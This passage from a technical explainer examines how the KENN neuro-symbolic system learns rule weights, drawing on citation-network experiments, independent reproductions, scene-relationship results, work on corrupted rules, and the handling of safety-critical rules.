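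The table compares the gains in percentage points. The figures for Relational Neural Machines (RNM) and Semantic-Based Regularization (SBR) come from Marra and colleagues, who ran each setting ten times.

| Training data | Inductive: KENN | RNM | SBR | Transductive: KENN | RNM | SBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 10.8 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| 25% | 4.2 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 7.3 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
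| 50% | 3.4 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| 75% | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

(The KENN columns subtract the published accuracies. The original table prints an inductive gain of 4.8 points at 10%, which doesn't match its own accuracies.)

KENN clearly improves on its own base network, but the comparison with the other two systems is less reliable. At 10%, Marra and colleagues' network scored 64.5% in the inductive version without rules, more than KENN scored with them, and a weaker network leaves more room for rules to help. Daniele and Serafini also found that averages over ten runs varied a lot, so they ran 500.

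Daniele and Serafini later repeated the experiment with three rule layers and 100 runs per setting. The inductive gain was 5.2 points at 10% but only 0.1 at 90%, where it could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.35).

They suggest that KENN and RNM beat SBR in the inductive version because both learn their rule weights. The transductive results count against this. SBR's weights were not learnable there either, yet it came within about half a point of RNM in every setting.

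### How far the weights moved

To see whether the weights reflect the data, Daniele and Serafini compared each rule's weight with its compliance, the share of a topic's citation links that lead to papers on the same topic. They plotted 3,000 points for each amount of training data, one per topic and run. In the plots, rules with higher compliance seem to get higher weights, especially with more training data, but they report no correlation coefficient. The 3,000 points come from only six rules, all of the same form.

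The topic "AI" had the lowest compliance, about one half, and its weight varied most between runs. Daniele and Serafini think the base network's random starting point causes this variation. A correction changes a prediction most when the logit is near zero, so the starting point affects whether the rule acts mainly on papers that obey it or on papers that don't.

The AI rule is useful even with a compliance of one half, because two randomly chosen papers would share a topic only one time in six if the six topics were equally common. If all six start out equally likely, the layer would have to add ln 5, or about 1.6, to the AI logit to predict a probability of one half. So even the worst rule in the experiment should have received a positive weight, and KENN was never given a rule it should ignore.

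The model probably couldn't have ignored a rule anyway. Werner, Layaïda and colleagues, in *Reproduce, Replicate, Reevaluate*, recovered the settings from the experiment's code. Every weight starts at 0.5, and training takes at most 300 steps with the Adam optimizer at a learning rate of 0.001. Adam therefore changes a parameter by at most about 0.001 per step, so no weight could fall below roughly 0.2. In practice the weights moved much less, ending between about 0.44 and 0.56 in 85 runs for each amount of training data.

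The inductive version also leaves very few citations to learn from. If 10% of the papers are for training, both ends of a citation fall in the training set only 1% of the time, which leaves about 47 of the 4,732 citations to learn the weights of six rules. The 5.7-point gain in that setting therefore comes almost entirely from the rules at the strength the developers chose. When 90% of the papers are for training, only about 47 citations link test papers, so the rules have almost nothing to act on. Daniele and Serafini attribute the small gain there to the network having learned the rules from plentiful data, but the lack of citations would also reduce it.

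A direct test of weight learning would compare KENN with a version whose weights are all fixed at 0.5. The published comparisons don't include this test.

### Independent reproductions

Werner and colleagues reran the transductive experiment with the original code, then rewrote the code using a different software library. They also tested both versions on Cora and PubMed, two other citation datasets. The table gives KENN's gain over its base network in percentage points.

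| Training data | Citeseer, original code | Citeseer, new code | Cora, original code | Cora, new code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.0 | 7.9 | 22.0 | 19.0 |
| 25% | 7.2 | 4.4 | 19.3 | 17.3 |
| 50% | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.7 | 15.2 |
| 75% | 5.8 | 5.6 | 15.9 | 14.7 |
| 90% | 4.9 | 5.8 | 15.6 | 17.0 |

The original code reproduced the published results almost exactly, and KENN beat its base network in every setting in the table. But results from the new code did not clearly support the claim that rules help most when data are scarce.

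On PubMed the gains were unreliable, and with 90% of the data they almost disappeared. These results are weak evidence about the method, because Werner and colleagues kept the Citeseer settings to make the two versions comparable. With 10% of the data, the base network classified 33% of the PubMed papers correctly, which is no better than guessing among three classes. A tuned network without rules reached 88% in their other study, on graph networks.

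The reproduction confirms that citation rules improve a network that doesn't take citations as input. It measured only accuracy, so it doesn't test the learned rule weights.

### Misleading neighbours

The graph-network study by Werner and colleagues gives better evidence about weights, because they tuned the learning rate and the weights could move further. On Citeseer, they chose a rate of 0.028 for a plain network with rule layers and took many steps in each pass through the data. The rules raised that network's accuracy from 71.0% to 80.7% on Cora and from 72.8% to 75.3% on Citeseer, averaged over 50 runs. Rules with higher compliance again got higher weights.

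The same rules got weights close to zero when they were added on top of a graph convolutional network. That network's predictions complied with the rules about as well without the rule layers as with them. How well a rule fits the data therefore doesn't determine its weight.

Werner and colleagues also grouped the Citeseer papers by how many of their neighbours had a different topic. The rules helped the plain network most when the neighbours were on the same topic. When most or all of them were on other topics, the network could do better without rules. One would expect this when each rule has a single weight, because lowering that weight weakens the rule for every paper on a topic, not just for those whose neighbours are on other topics.

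The plain network with rules still handled misleading neighbours better than the graph convolutional network. The graph network always mixes in information from each node's neighbours, so setting a rule's weight to zero removes only the rule layer's reliance on them.

### "Ride" without "on"

The clearest case of rule weights going to zero comes from a task on photographs. *Scenarios Interpretation with Prior Knowledge* (Daniele, 2018) introduced NIoS, a forerunner of KENN with the same kind of rule layer. NIoS predicted relationships between objects in photographs, such as "person rides horse", with 100 types of object and 70 types of relationship. The dataset had 4,000 training photographs and 1,000 test photographs.

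The table gives the percentage of labelled relationships that appear among a system's 50 or 100 highest-scoring predictions. "Unseen" means combinations of two objects and a relationship that never occur in the training pictures.

| System | All, top 50 | All, top 100 | Unseen, top 50 | Unseen, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic Tensor Networks | 78.6 | 91.9 | 46.3 | 70.2 |
| LKD (Yu and colleagues) | 85.6 | 94.7 | 54.2 | 74.7 |
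| NIoS | 86.0 | 91.9 | 69.0 | 83.8 |

NIoS did much better than Logic Tensor Networks on unseen combinations, although both used the same rules. Daniele suggests that learned weights may explain the difference. The results don't include NIoS without its rules or with fixed weights, so they don't isolate the effect of weight learning from the other differences between the systems. The Logic Tensor Networks row may also understate what that method can do. *Compensating Supervision Incompleteness with Prior Knowledge in Semantic Image Interpretation* (2019) reports that a version with logical rules outperformed LKD on this task. Daniele and Serafini used handwritten rules for the same task in their 2019 paper on KENN, and also report beating the best earlier methods.

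After training, many of the NIoS weights were zero, including the weight for the rule "if x rides y, then x is on y". The rule is sensible, but the labels didn't support it. Daniele hypothesizes that people tend to write down the most informative relationship, so someone who labels a picture "person rides horse" doesn't add "person on horse".

The zero weight helps the system predict what annotators write. This improves its test score because the test labels have the same gaps, so each extra prediction of "on" takes up one of the 50 places and usually adds nothing to the score. But a system meant to describe the picture has lost a true rule. Nobody can tell from the labels alone whether a rule with zero weight is false or is a true one that annotators took for granted.

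### Corrupted rules

None of the tests above includes a deliberately false rule. Song and Hoehndorf (2026), in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, corrupted rules, but in a system with fixed weights. Their network learns concepts without labels for them, as in the earlier work on reasoning shortcuts. When a combination of concepts violates a rule, the system multiplies that combination's score by e^(−βλ), where λ is the rule's weight and β sets the strength of all the rules together. A hard rule sets the score to zero.

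The earlier traffic light example has a true rule that red and green are never on together. Suppose both lights are off, the network gives each a probability of 0.1 of being on, and someone adds a false rule that the lights are never both off. If the false rule is hard, the correct combination gets a probability of zero. A training label that is possible only with both lights off then also gets a probability of zero, and the network receives no useful gradient. As a soft rule with βλ = 1, the false rule lowers the probability of the correct combination from 0.82 to 0.62, and training can continue.

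Song and Hoehndorf prove a general version of this. If corrupting the rules changes the total penalty of every combination by at most ε, the logarithm of its prior probability changes by at most 2βε. With β = 1 and ε = 1, the probability changes by a factor of at most 7.4. By contrast, one false hard rule can make the prior useless. In their tests, deleting rules at random gradually worsened the results, while the main failure came from adding a rule that favoured a shortcut.

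They suggest learning how reliable each rule is, or adding a gate that can close off a rule. It isn't obvious that task labels would be enough for this. In their model, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to λ is

β · (average violation overall − average violation given the correct label)

If the network has learned a shortcut, meaning it is certain about a wrong combination of concepts that still gives the right label, both averages cover only that combination. They are therefore equal, and the derivative is zero, so the weight of a rule that favours the shortcut would never fall. Some labels for the concepts would restore the signal.

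### Reading a weight as confidence

Daniele and Serafini say the learned weights make the system easier to interpret because they show how much each rule influences the predictions. That fairly describes what a weight measures in one trained system, but a rule's influence is different from how much confidence it deserves. Werner and colleagues say that KENN's weights can't be read directly as measures of confidence, and Baaj and Marquis make a similar point about NeuPSL's weights.

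Overlapping rules make the weights still harder to interpret. If a developer accidentally enters the same rule twice and its best single weight is 2.2, any two weights that add up to 2.2 give the same predictions. Copies that start at the same value also get the same gradients, so each ends at 1.1 and looks like a rule that holds 75% of the time instead of 90%. Rules that only partly overlap, such as "dogs are mammals" and "dogs are animals", can split the weight between them less predictably.

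A low weight can mean that a rule is false, the base network has already learned it, another rule covers it, the labels leave out its conclusion, or training stopped too early. One useful check is to remove the rule, retrain and compare accuracy on held-out data. Another is to measure how well a small set of carefully labelled examples satisfies the rule, which doesn't depend on the network.

### Rules that data shouldn't overrule

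Learning a weight from labels works poorly for safety rules. For example, a driving system might have the rule "if there is an unidentified object on the road, stop". If stopping was necessary in only 40% of such cases in the training data, the rule's conclusion is wrong more often than right, so KENN would lower its weight to zero. But if failing to stop is a hundred times worse than stopping needlessly, the car should stop whenever the probability that it needs to is above about 1%. Cross-entropy doesn't account for this difference in severity, so the learned weight can't reflect it. Biased data make the problem worse, for example if the records come mostly from drivers who took risks without having an accident.

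One response is to make such rules hard, using layers that guarantee they hold, so that the data no longer determine how strongly they apply. Song and Hoehndorf keep a rule hard only if the way the data are generated guarantees it, such as the rule that a handwritten digit has exactly one value. They treat traffic rules written by experts as soft. One of their test tasks comes with a rule that allows only three of the eight combinations of three binary digits, but the benchmark sometimes draws the other five, so a hard version of the rule would exclude inputs that actually occur.

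This criterion concerns truth, but a safety rule may be worth protecting even if it is often unnecessary. That depends on whether the rule constrains an action or a belief. A hard rule that the car must stop near an unidentified object can cause needless stops, but one that treats every unidentified object as a pedestrian would corrupt the predictions themselves, as in the earlier penguin example.

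A milder option is to set a minimum weight. KENN's code already restricts weights to between 0 and 500, and a developer could raise the lower limit to 2 for a safety rule. But the base network trains at the same time and can learn to lower its own logit by 2 whenever the rule applies, which cancels the rule. Freezing the base network before adding the rule prevents this. Leaving the prediction alone and changing the decision may be simpler, so that the car stops at any probability above 1%.

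For ordinary rules with exceptions, the weight could depend on the input. Suppose a citation rule holds for 95% of links in one kind of paper and 45% in another, and both kinds are equally common. A single weight has to fit the average of 70%, so the layer predicts 0.7 for every link. With a separate weight for each kind of paper, the layer could predict 0.95 for the first kind and leave its predictions for the other kind unchanged.

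Graph attention networks do something similar without rules, by learning how much attention to give each neighbour. In Werner and colleagues' tests, they scored 77.2% on Citeseer, compared with 74.8% for the graph convolutional network, which has no attention weights, but scored slightly lower than it on the other three data sets. An input-dependent weight can only separate exceptions that look different from the other cases, and it needs enough labelled exceptions to learn the difference. It also has more ways to switch a rule off, so it would discard "ride implies on" just as readily as a single weight does.
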